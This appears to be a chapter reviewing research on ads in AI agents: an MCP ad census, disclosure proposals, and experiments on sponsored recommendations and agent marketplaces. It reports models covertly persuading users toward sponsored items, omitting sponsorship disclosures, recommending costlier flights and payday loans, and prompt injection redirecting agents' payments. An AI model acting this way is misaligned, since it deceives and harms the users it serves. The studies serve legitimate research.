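Pouryousef and colleagues identified 173 ad networks that target AI agents, but only 10 servers mentioned one in their descriptions. One reason is that 107 of the networks serve only chat apps and other agent software, not tool servers. Server owners inserted 54% of the 5,163 distinct ads themselves, outside suppliers accounted for 4%, and the source of the other 42% was unknown. The researchers caution that a server owner's own ads are the easiest to identify, for example because the link runs through the owner's website. Many of the unknown ads may therefore come from networks.

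An ad network could require disclosure labels from all its customers at once, whereas owners who insert their own ads would each have to adopt a labeling rule.

Most of the owners' ads were affiliate links. For instance, a server called wem3.ai wraps links from the affiliate network Awin in redirects on its own site. An owner can add such a link to a result the search would have returned anyway, so the commission doesn't prove the ranking is biased. Sponsoring the item itself can more directly change which results appear and in what order, but the census found only 197 sponsored ads by server owners, on nine servers.

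The researchers also tested whether the ads depend on the query. They sent four queries to each tool, five times over an hour, and measured the overlap between two responses as the number of ads found in both divided by the number found in either. For example, two responses that contain four ads each and share three have an overlap of 3/5, or 0.6. Repeating a query gave an average overlap of 0.94. Changing the topic reduced the overlap by 0.42, and changing only the user's intent, usually by asking to buy the thing online, reduced it by 0.40.

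This doesn't necessarily mean that servers target their ads. If a shopping server adds an affiliate code to every product, a search for tents will return different affiliate links from a search for shoes. A change in the ads when the user wants to buy is better evidence of targeting, but the words "buy" and "online" would also change the results of an ordinary search.

### Missing labels and hidden destinations

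The researchers checked 6,499 ads for five pieces of information drawn from EU and US advertising rules.

| Information | Share of ads that include it |
|---|---|
| The advertiser's name | 30.0% |
| The commercial relationship | 28.7% |
| An explicit sponsored label | 9.3% |
| Separation from unpaid results | 6.5% |
| The reason for showing this ad | 5.5% |
| None of the five | 42.2% |

No ad included all five. A model could still recognise some of the unlabelled ads, for instance from a note that the server earns a commission. The model would have to infer the payment for the 42.2% from the link or from elsewhere in the server's description.

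Pouryousef and colleagues found that 64.9% of the links hide their destination, mostly behind a redirect on the server owner's website. An agent has to open such a link to learn which shop it leads to. Doing so may register a click that the advertiser has to pay for, so the researchers opened none. Shopify's links are easier to read, because an operator that hides them behind its own domain loses the commission.

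### Why a label may not reach the user

On a web page, the reader sees an ad next to its label, but a tool result goes to the model first. Suppose a server returns five hotels and puts "[Sponsored]" in front of one of them. The model reads the label as part of the text, chooses a hotel and writes a two-sentence recommendation. Because the user asked for a hotel, a model that tries to be brief may leave out the label with other details, such as the postcode. The operator's system prompt could also tell it to omit such labels.

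Pouryousef and colleagues examined only what the servers returned, so their census doesn't show how often labels disappear from the answers. They suggest replaying the recorded results through real MCP clients and counting the labels that remain.

Ads that a chat app places itself don't have this problem. An audit by Lurie and colleagues, cited by Pouryousef and colleagues, found that ChatGPT displays its ads below the answer, separate from the text the model writes. OpenAI controls the screen, so it can attach the label there. A tool server can only send a label to the model, which may leave it out of the answer.

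### An annotation that the client displays

Pouryousef and colleagues propose a standard annotation for every paid item in an MCP result. The server would put the annotation in fixed fields, and the client in the user's app could display it regardless of what the model writes. In the invented record below, a server that compares translation agencies lists Clausewright, the agency from the earlier example.

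| Field | Content | Who could check it |
|---|---|---|
| Item | Clausewright, German contracts into English, $4.50 | The user, from the bill |
| Sponsored | Yes | The client, if the link contains an affiliate code |
| Advertiser | Clausewright Ltd | Clausewright |
| Reason for selection | Translates legal German and paid for first place | An auditor who can rerun the search without the payment |
| Commercial relationship | Clausewright pays the server owner $1 per order | An auditor with access to payment records |
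| Destination | The order page on Clausewright's website | Anyone who opens the link |

The app could then show "Sponsored by Clausewright" next to the recommendation, though this helps only if users notice it. Placing the label is simple when results appear as a list. If the model mentions Clausewright within a paragraph, the client has to match the name to the right record. If the model has combined several results, the client could list the paid ones below the answer. An agent that places orders by itself would have to show the label when it asks the user for approval. Without an approval step, the user would learn of the payment only afterwards, if at all.

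The operator owns the client, so the proposal works best when only the server owner profits from an ad and the operator has little reason to hide the label. Under Shopify's program, however, the operator earns the commission. Shopify already sends the operator a machine-readable mark with the exact rate, which is more than most ads in the census include, but the user learns of it only if the operator displays it. A standard for annotations would therefore have to bind clients as well as servers.

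### Checking that an annotation is true

A server owner could also declare that a paid item is unpaid. Pouryousef and colleagues suggest that clients and directories check each declaration against the links in the same result. This would catch an owner who marks an item as unpaid but leaves an affiliate code in the link. In the census, 41.7% of the ad links contained such a code.

It wouldn't catch a flat monthly fee for first place, because the fee doesn't appear in the link. Clausewright would know about the fee but has little reason to reveal it. A rival agency that refused to pay the same fee would have more reason to complain, though its only evidence might be the server owner's offer. Otherwise, an auditor needs payment records from the server owner or from whoever pays the commissions. Shopify, for example, knows which operators it has paid and at what rate, and could confirm this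 to an auditor without publishing it.

Checks matter because honest labelling can reduce a server's sales. Pouryousef and colleagues cite experiments in which agents were less likely to choose an item labelled "Sponsored". If clients treat a missing annotation as proof that an item is unpaid, server owners who leave it out will take sales from those who label honestly. Clients could instead display "payment status unknown" for every server that doesn't provide annotations, which would give owners of servers without ads a reason to say so.

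The annotation would cover only payment, but sellers can also write their listings to steer the agents that read them. *Welcome to the Age of Agent Ads* (Davidson, Šakota and colleagues, 2026) found that none of the 15 platforms surveyed has a policy that protects the agent as a reader.

### Who could make the annotation standard

MCP is the only thing that all these servers have in common, so Pouryousef and colleagues want the annotation to become part of the protocol. Making it optional would probably not be enough. MCP already lets servers mark a tool as read-only, but about a third of the 463,551 tools that the researchers considered safe to call lacked this marking and had to be judged by their names. Owners lose nothing by marking a tool as read-only, so an annotation that may reduce their sales would probably be even less common. Popular assistants and directories could speed up adoption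 by refusing to list servers that lack the proposed annotation.

Gamba, Romero and Schoenebeck (2026), in *Agentic AI*, criticise how MCP's rules are made. The Agentic AI Foundation, which hosts MCP, has a governing board of its highest-paying members: AWS, Anthropic, Block, Bloomberg, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. User organisations have no formal standing, and people harmed by a decision have no procedure for contesting it. Gamba and colleagues contrast this with the Internet Architecture Board, which directs that protocol decisions favour end users when interests conflict.

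Anyone can propose a change to the MCP specification, the maintainers meet every two weeks and publish their notes, and an open licence lets anyone run their own client and servers. Gamba and colleagues acknowledge this openness but argue that membership tier decides the outcomes. However, the board powers they list concern budgets, investments and membership criteria. Gamba and colleagues don't show that the board has decided on any technical proposal, so a user group with a good proposal for ad labels might well succeed. If the maintainers rejected it, though, the group would have nowhere to appeal.

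Google, Microsoft and OpenAI also run advertising services that are on the census's list of ad networks. They might welcome labels on ads from tool servers, which compete with the ads in their own apps, but be less keen on a rule that also covered those apps.

Online advertising offers a precedent for such a standard. In 2017 the Coalition for Better Ads, which Google co-founded with advertising and publishing groups, published a list of unacceptable ad formats. From 2019 Google's Chrome browser filtered out, for all users, ads that broke these standards, including for users who had never installed an ad blocker. Gamba and colleagues object that consumer groups and the volunteers who maintain ad-blocking lists had no formal say in the standards. Chrome's reach and this objection are both relevant to MCP, because companies that control popular software can spread a rule quickly but can also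 choose one that doesn't restrict their own business.

Users can't easily protect themselves. Volunteers can maintain ad-blocking lists because anyone can inspect the ads on a web page, but usually only the company that hosts an AI agent can read its tool results. EasyList, the main public list for ad blockers, matched only 4.5% of the ad links in the census. Many of the links start on the server owner's or the shop's own website, so blocking those sites would also block their ordinary content.

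Nottingham (2026), in *What's Missing in the ‘Agentic’ Story*, compares AI agents with web browsers. A browser limits what every website can do on the user's computer, and companies negotiate these limits publicly in standards bodies. Nottingham calls this a form of collective bargaining, because all users get the same protection without negotiating with each site alone. Users can also switch to another browser. AI agents have no agreed role of this kind, so users of someone else's agent have little assurance that it works for them. Applied to ads, the comparison suggests that every client should display payments in the same way, so that users don't have to study each server's policy.

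Browsers also show the limits of this protection. Google restricted what ad blockers could do when it redesigned the interface for Chrome extensions. The ad blocker uBlock Origin still works fully on Firefox, but Chrome users had to switch browsers to keep it. Similarly, if an assistant didn't display paid placements, a user who wanted to see them would have to switch to a competitor that did, and would lose the history and connected services they had built up.

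Nottingham grants that it is hard to set limits for AI agents while companies are still working out what agents are for. This is a good reason to be cautious about restricting which tools an agent may call, but a much weaker reason to delay requiring clients to display payments, because agents could still use the same tools and recommend the same products.

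## Experiments on sponsored recommendations and labels

Labelling a paid recommendation helps users only if they notice the label and take it into account. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) tested this with people choosing e-books. When a chatbot tried to persuade them, more than half chose a sponsored book even though it carried a label.

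### Two experiments with 2,012 readers

Salvi and colleagues preregistered two experiments, recording their predictions and methods before collecting data. The 2,012 participants lived in the US and read e-books at least once or twice a week. Each chose one book, which they expected to receive, from a catalogue of 5,495 Kindle titles with an average price of $7.40. The software randomly selected one in five of the displayed books to treat as sponsored, so sponsored books were on average no better or worse than the rest.

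The experiments had five conditions:

- **Search placement:** an ordinary search page with the sponsored books at the top.
- **Chat placement:** a chatbot that showed the sponsored book first but described all books neutrally.
- **Persuasion:** a chatbot with instructions to push the sponsored book strongly and never reveal this.
- **Persuasion with label:** a chatbot with the same instructions to push, but with a warning beforehand and a "Sponsored" label next to the book.
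- **Concealed persuasion:** a chatbot with instructions to push the sponsored book without raising suspicion.

Each chatbot ran on one of five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. The researchers found no significant differences between the models.

| Condition | Chose a sponsored book | Reported noticing bias | Detection accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search placement | 22.4% | 11.7% | 2.9% |
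| Chat placement | 26.8% | 10.7% | 3.6% |
| Persuasion | 61.2% | 22.3% | 17.9% |
| Persuasion with label | 55.5% | 39.9% | 35.1% |
| Concealed persuasion | 40.7% | 14.6% | 9.5% |

Detection accuracy is the share of the books a participant named as promoted that were really sponsored. Participants who noticed no bias scored zero.

Someone choosing at random would pick a sponsored book 20% of the time. Placing sponsored books first raised the rate only slightly above that, and the difference between search and chat was not significant. Adding an instruction to persuade in chat raised the rate 34 percentage points above chat placement alone.

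About 11% of participants in the two placement conditions reported bias, but those who did were not much better than chance at naming the sponsored books. Some people apparently suspect bias whatever they see. Concealed persuasion led 41% of participants to choose a sponsored book, but it raised the share who reported bias by only 3 or 4 points, which was not significant.

The chatbots persuaded partly by underselling the other books. In the persuasion condition, they wrote an average of 67 more words about a sponsored book than about the others, and added caveats or warnings to the other books much more often. Conversations with more of these caveats were more likely to end with a sponsored choice. This is only a correlation, because the experiment did not control when the chatbots used caveats. Provably false claims in favour of sponsored books were rare, so fact-checking the chatbots would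 have caught little of this.

### Whether participants regretted their choice

After choosing, participants could keep the book or take $1 instead. Between 30% and 39% kept it, with no significant differences between conditions. Salvi and colleagues conclude that the chatbots had created genuine conviction. The choice is a fairly weak test of that, because the alternative was a dollar rather than the book the participant would have chosen without the chatbot. The catalogue search also returned books close to the request, so a reader steered from one thriller to another may have lost little.

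The researchers then told participants which books had been sponsored and let them decide again. The share who kept their book fell by about 5 points in each of the three persuasion conditions, compared with 3.2 points with chat placement and 1.2 points with search placement. These changes are small partly because most participants had already taken the dollar. In the persuasion condition, about 152 people had kept their book, and 26 of them gave it up, about one in six. Five others switched from the dollar back to the book.

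Participants who had seen the label and warning changed their minds about as often as those who had seen neither. The first group already knew that the chatbot would promote some books, but they still seem to have learned something new from the full explanation.

### What the 5.7-point difference shows

The share of sponsored choices fell from 61.2% to 55.5% with the label and warning, but this 5.7-point difference is not statistically significant. The 95% confidence interval, adjusted for the researchers' ten comparisons, runs from a 15.2-point reduction to a 3.8-point increase, so the label and warning could have reduced sponsored choices considerably, had no effect, or increased them slightly.

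The experiment was too small to distinguish a modest effect of labels from no effect. Salvi and colleagues planned for about 400 people per condition, enough to detect a difference of about 10 points. If the true effect were 5.7 points, a study would need roughly 1,200 people per condition to have an 80% chance of detecting it, even without correcting for multiple comparisons. The finding that labels "do not significantly reduce persuasion" therefore does not show that they have no effect.

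But the label did not undo the persuasion. Participants who saw it chose sponsored books 28.6 percentage points more often than those whose chatbot only placed the books first (confidence interval 19.5 to 37.8). Even if the label reduced sponsored choices by 15.2 points, the largest reduction within the confidence interval for its effect, their share would still be 46%. A regulator that required only labels would leave most of this influence in place.

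The comparison has other weaknesses. Participants in the persuasion condition took part in January 2026 and those shown the label took part in February, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. The label also came with the warning, which makes it impossible to separate their effects. In some conversations the model presented sponsorship as a sign of quality, which could have weakened the label's effect. It is also unclear how many participants saw the label, because the survey question was about noticing bias, and participants who saw the label may not have regarded an openly labelled promotion as bias.

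Besides labels, Salvi and colleagues suggest separating recommendations from commercial goals, auditing system prompts, and limiting the persuasive techniques that shopping agents may use. Their results give some support to separating recommendations from commercial goals, since the chatbots without a sales instruction shifted few choices. They did not test audits or limits on persuasive techniques.

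### Twenty-three models with a sponsor in the prompt

The chatbots in the book experiments were instructed to persuade users. An operator could instead give a milder instruction and let the model decide how strongly to promote a product. *Ads in AI Chatbots?* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 23 models this way, using a flight-booking assistant whose system prompt suggested favouring certain airlines. The study had no human participants; the researchers wrote the user's messages and counted how often the models gave each type of reply.

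They describe seven situations in which the user's and the company's interests conflict:

1. The sponsored product costs more but is otherwise equal.
2. The user has already chosen another brand.
3. The assistant could use flattering language or lies to bias a comparison.
4. The user might hesitate if they knew about the sponsorship.
5. The sponsored product has a flaw.
6. The assistant could do the task itself instead of recommending a paid service.
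7. The sponsored service would probably harm the user.

In the simplest test, the assistant could recommend either of two comparable flights, and the sponsored one cost about twice as much. Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the sponsored flight more than half the time. Grok 4.1 Fast did so in 83% of trials, GPT-5.1 in 50%, Gemini 3 Pro in 37% and Claude 4.5 Opus in 28%. On average, models recommended it to users who appeared wealthy 64% of the time and to those who appeared poorer 49% of the time, although wealthy users also got nothing extra for the higher price.

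Wu and colleagues also varied the commission and the user's wealth, and modelled the choice as

log-odds of recommending the sponsored flight = α + β·(c_n − c_s)/w + γ·r·c_s

Here c_s and c_n are the prices of the sponsored flight and the other flight, w is the user's wealth and r is the commission rate. The constant α measures a model's general leaning towards the sponsor, β how much the model responds to the user's loss relative to their wealth, and γ how much it responds to the commission in dollars. If the flights cost $1,350 and $600, for example, the user's loss is $750, which is 15% of $5,000 but 1.5% of $50,000. Most models responded to the user's wealth, and less consistently to the commission. Even when the user could afford only the cheaper ticket, the models recommended the more expensive one 21% of the time on average.

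### Interruptions and omitted sponsorships

In the second test, the user asked to book a flight with a specific airline that was not a sponsor. Every model sometimes brought up a more expensive sponsored flight instead of just booking the requested one. GPT-5.1 did so in more than 80% of trials, and Grok 4.1 Fast did so in all of them.

When models mentioned the sponsored flight, they failed to disclose the sponsorship in 65% of cases on average. They left out prices in 21% of cases, and the researchers found no false statements about the flights. Claude 4.5 Opus had recommended the sponsored flight relatively rarely in the first test, but when it mentioned such a flight, it omitted the sponsorship at least 95% of the time. An operator that tests only which flights a model recommends may therefore miss its failure to disclose sponsorship.

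Wu and colleagues call these omissions concealment, but a model may also leave out the sponsorship because nobody asked about it. Either way, the user doesn't learn about the sponsorship unless the app itself displays it, as in the proposal for tool results.

Another test involved payday loans, which are very expensive short-term loans. The system prompt told the assistant to promote payday lenders when this was necessary for the user's benefit, and the user described serious money problems. Nine of the ten models tested recommended the lenders at least 60% of the time. Claude 4.5 Opus recommended them in at most 1% of trials, so a model can decline a harmful promotion without refusing to help the user.

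Telling a model to put users first doesn't always work. With GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini, an instruction to act only in the customer's interest increased sponsored recommendations in most cases, often to more than 90%. Many other models followed the instruction, at least partly. An operator that writes such a rule in good faith would still have to test whether its model follows it.

### A replication and the choice of judge

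*Just Ask for a Table* (Maier, Sopa and colleagues, 2026) repeated these tests on ten open-weight models and on GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o, the only two models also in the original study. The sponsored flight cost $1,200 to $1,500 and the other $500 to $700. The open-weight models recommended the sponsored flight in 46.9% of trials on average, ranging from 17% for Phi-4-mini to 81% for Qwen3.5-9B. The two GPT models averaged 53.0%. The general result therefore holds for a mostly different set of models, though rates vary widely.

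The replication also found that models respond little to the size of the commission. With GPT-3.5 Turbo, raising the commission from 1% to 20% changed the rate of sponsored recommendations by only a few points, and not always upwards. Raising the user's wealth from $500 to $200,000 increased that rate by about 80 points. GPT-3.5 Turbo is an old model, but the result suggests that a small commission in the prompt may distort advice as much as a large one. If so, limiting commissions would mainly weaken the operator's incentive to write such a prompt, rather than the prompt's effect on the advice.

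The percentages depend heavily on which model classifies the replies. Maier and colleagues gave the same 1,000 replies to three judge models. GPT-4o classified 47% as recommending the sponsored flight, gpt-oss-120b 65%, and GPT-4o mini 71%. The share classified as concealing the sponsorship ranged from 5% to 34%. The original study also used GPT-4o to judge concealment, so its average concealment rate of 65% could be quite different with another judge.

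The payday-loan result needs even more caution. Maier and colleagues report that GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o promoted such loans in all 200 trials and the open-weight models in 958 of 1,000. However, they counted any reply that contained a lender's name or a phrase such as "payday loan" as promotion, so a reply that warned the user against payday loans would also count. They estimate from 30 replies that this inflates the figures by less than 2%, but that sample is too small for such a precise estimate.

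### Asking for a table

Maier and colleagues then tested whether users could protect themselves by adding a short instruction to their request.

| What the user adds | Sponsored recommendations, ten open-weight models | Sponsored recommendations, two OpenAI models |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 46.9% | 53.0% |
| Act as my independent travel adviser | 20.1% | 16.5% |
| Disregard instructions to favour sponsors | 3.7% | 1.5% |
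| Pick the cheapest flight with an acceptable schedule | 2.4% | 6.5% |
| List all flights in a neutral table, then pick the cheapest acceptable one | 1.0% | 0.0% |

The most effective instruction, a user's request for a table, almost eliminated sponsored recommendations. It worked much better than an instruction from the operator. GPT-4o's rate of sponsored recommendations fell from 45% to 26% when the system prompt told it to act only for the customer, and to zero when the user asked for a table.

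The title overstates the table's role, though, because the successful instruction also told the model to pick the cheapest acceptable flight. On the open-weight models, that rule worked nearly as well without a table. The experiments did not include a request for a table without a rule for choosing.

The distinction matters when quality is more important than price. Someone who needs a contract translated may not want the cheapest service, and a table's accuracy column may contain only the services' own claims. A table also can't include a service that the router or tool server left out.

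Maier and colleagues regard AI literacy as the most effective response to sponsored advice, because teaching people one sentence takes less effort than retraining every commercial assistant. But the people who most need the sentence don't suspect anything is wrong. In the book experiments, 78% of participants facing an undisclosed sales pitch reported no bias. Users would also have to remember the sentence for every request, and an operator could change its system prompt to counter it.

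The instruction would be more useful as a default: an assistant could show a comparison before every paid recommendation, which would also help users who had never heard of the problem. An operator that earns commissions has little reason to do this voluntarily. Maier and colleagues expect price-comparison sites to limit how much sponsored assistants can overcharge, as they did for air fares. This may work for flights, whose prices are easy to compare, but comparison sites often earn commissions themselves. The researchers acknowledge that neither literacy nor comparison sites would protect someone in financial distress from a predatory loan.

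### Steering by the choice of question

An assistant can also favour a sponsor before it recommends anything, by choosing what to ask the user. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (Li, 2026) studies this with a final recommender that isn't told who the sponsor is.

Suppose a user needs a contract translated and the assistant is choosing between Clausewright (the invented agency from earlier) and a rival. Clausewright is the sponsor. Both charge the same price and preserve the page layout equally well, so they differ only in accuracy and speed, each scored out of 10.

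| | Importance to the user | Clausewright | Rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 70% | 5 | 9 |
| Speed | 30% | 9 | 5 |
| Value to the user | | 6.2 | 7.8 |

A neutral assistant would ask whether accuracy or speed matters more. The user would answer accuracy and get the rival. An assistant that favours Clausewright would instead ask whether speed or page layout matters more. The user, who doesn't care about layout, would truthfully answer speed and get Clausewright.

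The recommender now has information that speed matters more than layout, but none about accuracy. If it started with no information about the user's priorities, it would estimate the importance of speed at about one half, accuracy at one third and layout at one sixth. On this estimate Clausewright is the better choice, so an unbiased recommender would pick it. The user loses 1.6 points of value even though nobody has lied or altered the ranking.

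Another user might weight speed at 70% and accuracy at 30%. This user would answer the loaded question the same way, but Clausewright would be the better choice for them. Someone who reads only the answer and the recommendation can't tell the two users apart. The question is a better clue, because it asks about a feature on which the two services don't differ and leaves out the rival's main advantage.

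Li tested this with simulated shoppers whose preferences were fixed in advance. Each case had two products and three numerical attributes, and one model wrote a question under each of three instructions:

- With a neutral instruction, the recommender chose the sponsored product in 40% of 40 cases.
- When the instruction mentioned that the platform would benefit from the sponsored product but asked the model to remain helpful, the share was still 40%.
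- When the instruction told the model to ask about the sponsor's advantage and leave out the rival's, the share rose to 70%.

The directed question led to a worse choice in 12 cases and a better choice in none. A second recommender model made the same choices when given the same questions and answers.

The test uses 40 synthetic cases, made from 20 situations that each appear twice with a different sponsor. All the cases follow the same template, so the increase of 30 points is weak evidence about real shoppers. With the mild incentive, which had no effect, the model asked about both relevant attributes in 39 of 40 cases. Li therefore shows that loaded questions can work, but not that assistants ask them when an operator merely has something to gain. Operators may still become interested, given the work Li cites by Bhawalkar, Psomas and Wang on how to auction sponsored questions.

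A judge model that reviewed 20 of the directed cases found every recommendation consistent with the user's answer, although five were clearly worse for the user. When the judge assessed whether each question covered the main trade-off, it found that none did. An auditor would therefore need to see the questions and the options' attributes as well as the recommendations.

In this set-up, asking a second, neutral question when the first left too much uncertainty removed almost all of the loss. Asking the neutral question from the start worked at least as well and was quicker.

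### Ads below the answer

OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT in January 2026. According to Maier and colleagues, the pilot reportedly reached annualised revenue of about $100 million within six weeks. These ads appear below the answer, whereas in the persuasion conditions of the book experiments, the same model gave advice and made the sales pitch.

Among those experiments, chat placement is the closest to ChatGPT's design, and it led only 26.8% of participants to a sponsored book. It resembles that design only loosely, because the sponsored book was one of the chatbot's own recommendations and had no label. An ad that is separate from the answer would probably mislead fewer people.

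Keeping ads separate from the answer may also help preserve its quality. *Ads that Talk Back*, a 2024 study of ads inside chatbot answers, found that instructing models to include ads lowered their performance on some benchmarks by roughly 2%. Current models might not show this small loss.

Placing an ad below an answer doesn't prove that the answer is independent of the advertiser. Operators such as OpenAI can promise that advertisers don't influence answers, but users can't verify this from the screen. Schneier on Security's *Could ChatGPT Convince You to Buy Something?* raises the same concern about politics, where a model might favour a party that has paid the company.

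An outside auditor could send the same questions from accounts with and without ads and count how often the answers recommend an advertiser. If the true rates were 25% and 20%, the auditor would need about 1,100 answers from each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. This comparison would miss a bias that affected both kinds of account. To find such a bias, the auditor could compare answers before and after a company starts advertising, though the company might have improved its product in the meantime. Access to the system prompts would help with both comparisons.

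### From books and flights to AI services

All of this evidence comes from settings that differ from choosing an AI service. Participants in the book experiments chose books that cost about $7 and used the chatbot only once. Someone who relies on an assistant for years might learn to distrust its recommendations, or trust it so much that they stop checking. Bad advice about novels is also easier to correct through experience than bad advice about translations, though people might check more carefully when an important contract is at stake.

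The book experiments also assigned sponsors at random. Salvi and colleagues point out that a real advertiser could choose the users most likely to want its product, which might make persuasion more effective. But their persuasion prompt was unusually forceful, and in it they told the models that participants had consented to being deceived. A company that wants to keep its customers might use a milder prompt. The flight tests suggest that a mild prompt can still change a recommendation, but they don't show how many users would follow the recommendation.

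In the test closest to a choice between AI services, Wu and colleagues asked ten models for help with a maths problem while the system prompt promoted study services such as Chegg and Photomath. All ten solved the problem themselves, so sending the user elsewhere would have been unnecessary. Claude 4.5 Opus still mentioned a sponsored service in 25% of replies and Grok 4.1 Fast in 47%, while GPT-5.1 never did.

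A model that keeps a task it can't do, instead of passing it on, could harm the user and benefit its developer. None of these experiments tests whether assistants favour their own developer's services in this way. There is some evidence of a related bias. Li cites work by Zheng and colleagues on models that favour their own answers when acting as judges. This bias could matter if an assistant compares several services' outputs before choosing one, but it differs from steering users to the developer's own services.

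A direct test could adapt the flight experiments. Researchers would give assistants from several developers the same descriptions of AI services, attach the developers' names to them at random, and count how often each assistant chose the service with its own developer's name. Suppose ChatGPT picked the service labelled "OpenAI" in 60% of trials, while assistants from other companies picked it in 40%. The 20-point gap would suggest self-preference, since the descriptions would be equally good on average. It wouldn't show whether ChatGPT was following a commercial instruction or the model had learned more about its own developer's products. Repeating the test through the developer's API, without the app's system prompt, could help separate the two.

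## Magentic Marketplace and the auctions that match requests to agents

An assistant can also choose badly when no sponsor has paid for the choice. In October 2025, researchers at Microsoft and Arizona State University released Magentic Marketplace, an open-source simulation of a market in which AI agents buy from other AI agents. Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) found in *Magentic Marketplace* that every model they tested strongly favoured the first offer it received. In such a market, a business may gain more by answering quickly than by making a better offer.

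### How the simulated market works

Each customer in the simulation has an agent that buys, and each business has one that sells. The agents can take five actions: both kinds can send text messages and fetch new messages, only customers' agents can search for businesses and pay, and only businesses' agents can send order proposals. A proposal lists items, quantities and prices, and the customer's agent accepts it by paying.

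The customers and businesses are invented. The businesses in each market are either Mexican restaurants or building contractors, and a market has either 33 customers and 99 businesses or 100 customers and 300 businesses. Each customer wants one to three items and one or two features, such as parking or live music. At the start, the customer's agent doesn't know which businesses can meet the request or at what price, and the businesses don't know the customer's budget.

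Magentic Marketplace measures a customer's utility as U = V·F − P. V is the value of having the request met, set at twice the average price of the items, and P is the price paid. F is 1 if the order includes every requested item and feature and 0 if anything is missing. For a meal that costs $15 on average, V is $30. A restaurant that meets the whole request for $14 gives the customer a utility of $16, while one that charges $12 but lacks the live music the customer asked for gives a utility of −$12. Consumer welfare is the sum of all customers' utilities.

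The models included GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.5, and three smaller open models. None of the agents earned a commission or was told to favour anyone, so the losses came from their mistakes.

### Search results and fake awards

When the simulation gave each buyer the three businesses that best matched the request, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the highest possible welfare. Welfare was lower with an ordinary keyword search, but the commercial models still did better than a simple rule that picks the cheapest business with the right menu and ignores the other features.

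Raising the number of search results from 3 to 100 reduced welfare by 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 and 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning, so its loss might have been smaller with more. Most models contacted only a few businesses no matter how many they saw. Gemini 2.5 Flash contacted all of them, but this didn't improve its choices.

Magentic Marketplace also let some businesses manipulate their descriptions with fake awards, invented reviews, food-poisoning scares about rivals, or prompt injection, which hides instructions to the buyer's agent in the text. Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted almost all of this. With GPT-4o and two of the open models, prompt injection often redirected every payment to the manipulator. The better models in Magentic Marketplace were considerably harder to fool than Prakash's simulated router, which accepted all inflated claims of quality.

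### The first proposal usually wins

The models that resisted fake awards still favored whichever seller replied first. Depending on the model and the market, buyers accepted the first proposal they received 60% to 100% of the time. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached 100% in some conditions. The preference was weakest when GPT-4.1 hired contractors, where it accepted the first proposal 60% of the time and the third 13.3%.

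The order of the search results mattered much less. GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash chose almost evenly among businesses listed first, second and third. The difference is probably because an agent reads a list all at once but receives proposals one by one, and can pay before it has seen the second.

The test of list positions used three identical businesses. If the test of arrival order did too, the customer lost nothing when the agent accepted the first proposal. But an agent that pays at once can't check whether later offers are better. Bansal and colleagues suspect that the bias toward first proposals also contributes to the poor results with long search lists, because an agent that contacts many unsuitable businesses is more likely to get a bad offer first.

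Suppose three translation agencies each answer 1,000 requests, earn $1 on each job they win, and face buyers with GPT-4.1's preferences. An agency that always answers last wins 133 jobs, and one that always answers first wins 600, so moving from last to first is worth $467. Clausewright, the invented agency from earlier, could answer first by quoting before it reads the contract. A rival that checks the contract for difficult clauses before quoting would quote more accurately but lose most of the work.

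An operator could exploit the bias as well. If its marketplace delivers the messages, the operator can delay a rival's proposal by a few seconds, and the assistant will pick the operator's partner. The assistant needs no instruction to do this, so an auditor who read the system prompt would find nothing wrong with it.

### Later tests of the same weakness

*PriceBench* (Kireyev, 2026) gave 28 models 3,600 choices among New York hotels and showed each choice in two orders. Five small open models took the hotel listed earlier 88% to 100% of the time. The other 23, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Haiku 4.5, chose according to the hotels themselves, though some still favoured one position. Given the same choices between two hotels, GPT-5.4 picked rooms averaging $247 a night, while Phi-4 Mini's averaged $393.

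PriceBench shows all the hotels at once, so it tests the effect of list order rather than arrival order. Its results suggest that capable models do compare offers when they have to wait for all the offers to arrive.

Early offers still influence agents in newer simulations. In *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (2026), the first posted price influenced traders on both sides of the market, even though those on the opposite side were free to ignore it. *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets* (2026) describes an agent that sells to one of three buyers. Before training, the agent pursued the buyer who opened at $10.50, slightly above the others, and never learned that another buyer could pay up to $40.11. After training, it quoted its list price of $34.99 to all three before settling on one. This is a single example, and the untrained agent favored the highest opening bid rather than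 the earliest, but the comparison suggests that training can teach an agent to consider every offer.

None of these three studies repeats the arrival test from Magentic Marketplace on 2026 models, so it is unclear whether current assistants still pay the first business to reply.

### Three simple changes of rule

Even with current models, a marketplace could require a minimum number of offers before payment, or hold all offers until a deadline. It could then shuffle them. Suppose three agencies answer a request. After subtracting the price, the first offer is worth $4 to the user and arrives after 1 second, the second is worth $6 and arrives after 5 seconds, and the third is worth $8 and arrives after 20 seconds.

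| Rule | Agent that takes the first offer it reads | Agent that compares the offers it has |
|---|---|---|
| Pay as soon as an offer arrives | $4 | $4 |
| Wait for two offers | $4 | $6 |
| Wait 30 seconds, list offers by arrival | $4 | $8 |
| Wait 30 seconds, shuffle the offers | $6 on average | $8 |

Shuffling removes the reward for speed, but an agent that doesn't compare offers then gets only an average one. With GPT-4.1's milder bias, the user's expected gain would rise from $5.07 to $6.00. The deadline helps much more if the agent compares the offers, as most models in PriceBench did.

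A minimum number of offers is the easiest rule to get around. Clausewright could meet a minimum of two by registering a second agent that always sends a worse offer. The rule also needs a time limit, because a request with only one suitable service would otherwise never reach the minimum. Waiting for offers adds a delay that matters for a short chat reply but hardly for a contract. The time limit also excludes any service that needs longer to prepare a quote.

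Whoever holds the offers until the deadline can also read them, so a marketplace operator could tell a favoured agency what the others have quoted and let it undercut them at the last second. Encrypting the offers until the deadline would prevent this. Bansal and colleagues didn't test any of these rules, although their simulation would be a good place to test them.

### Auctions for a single request

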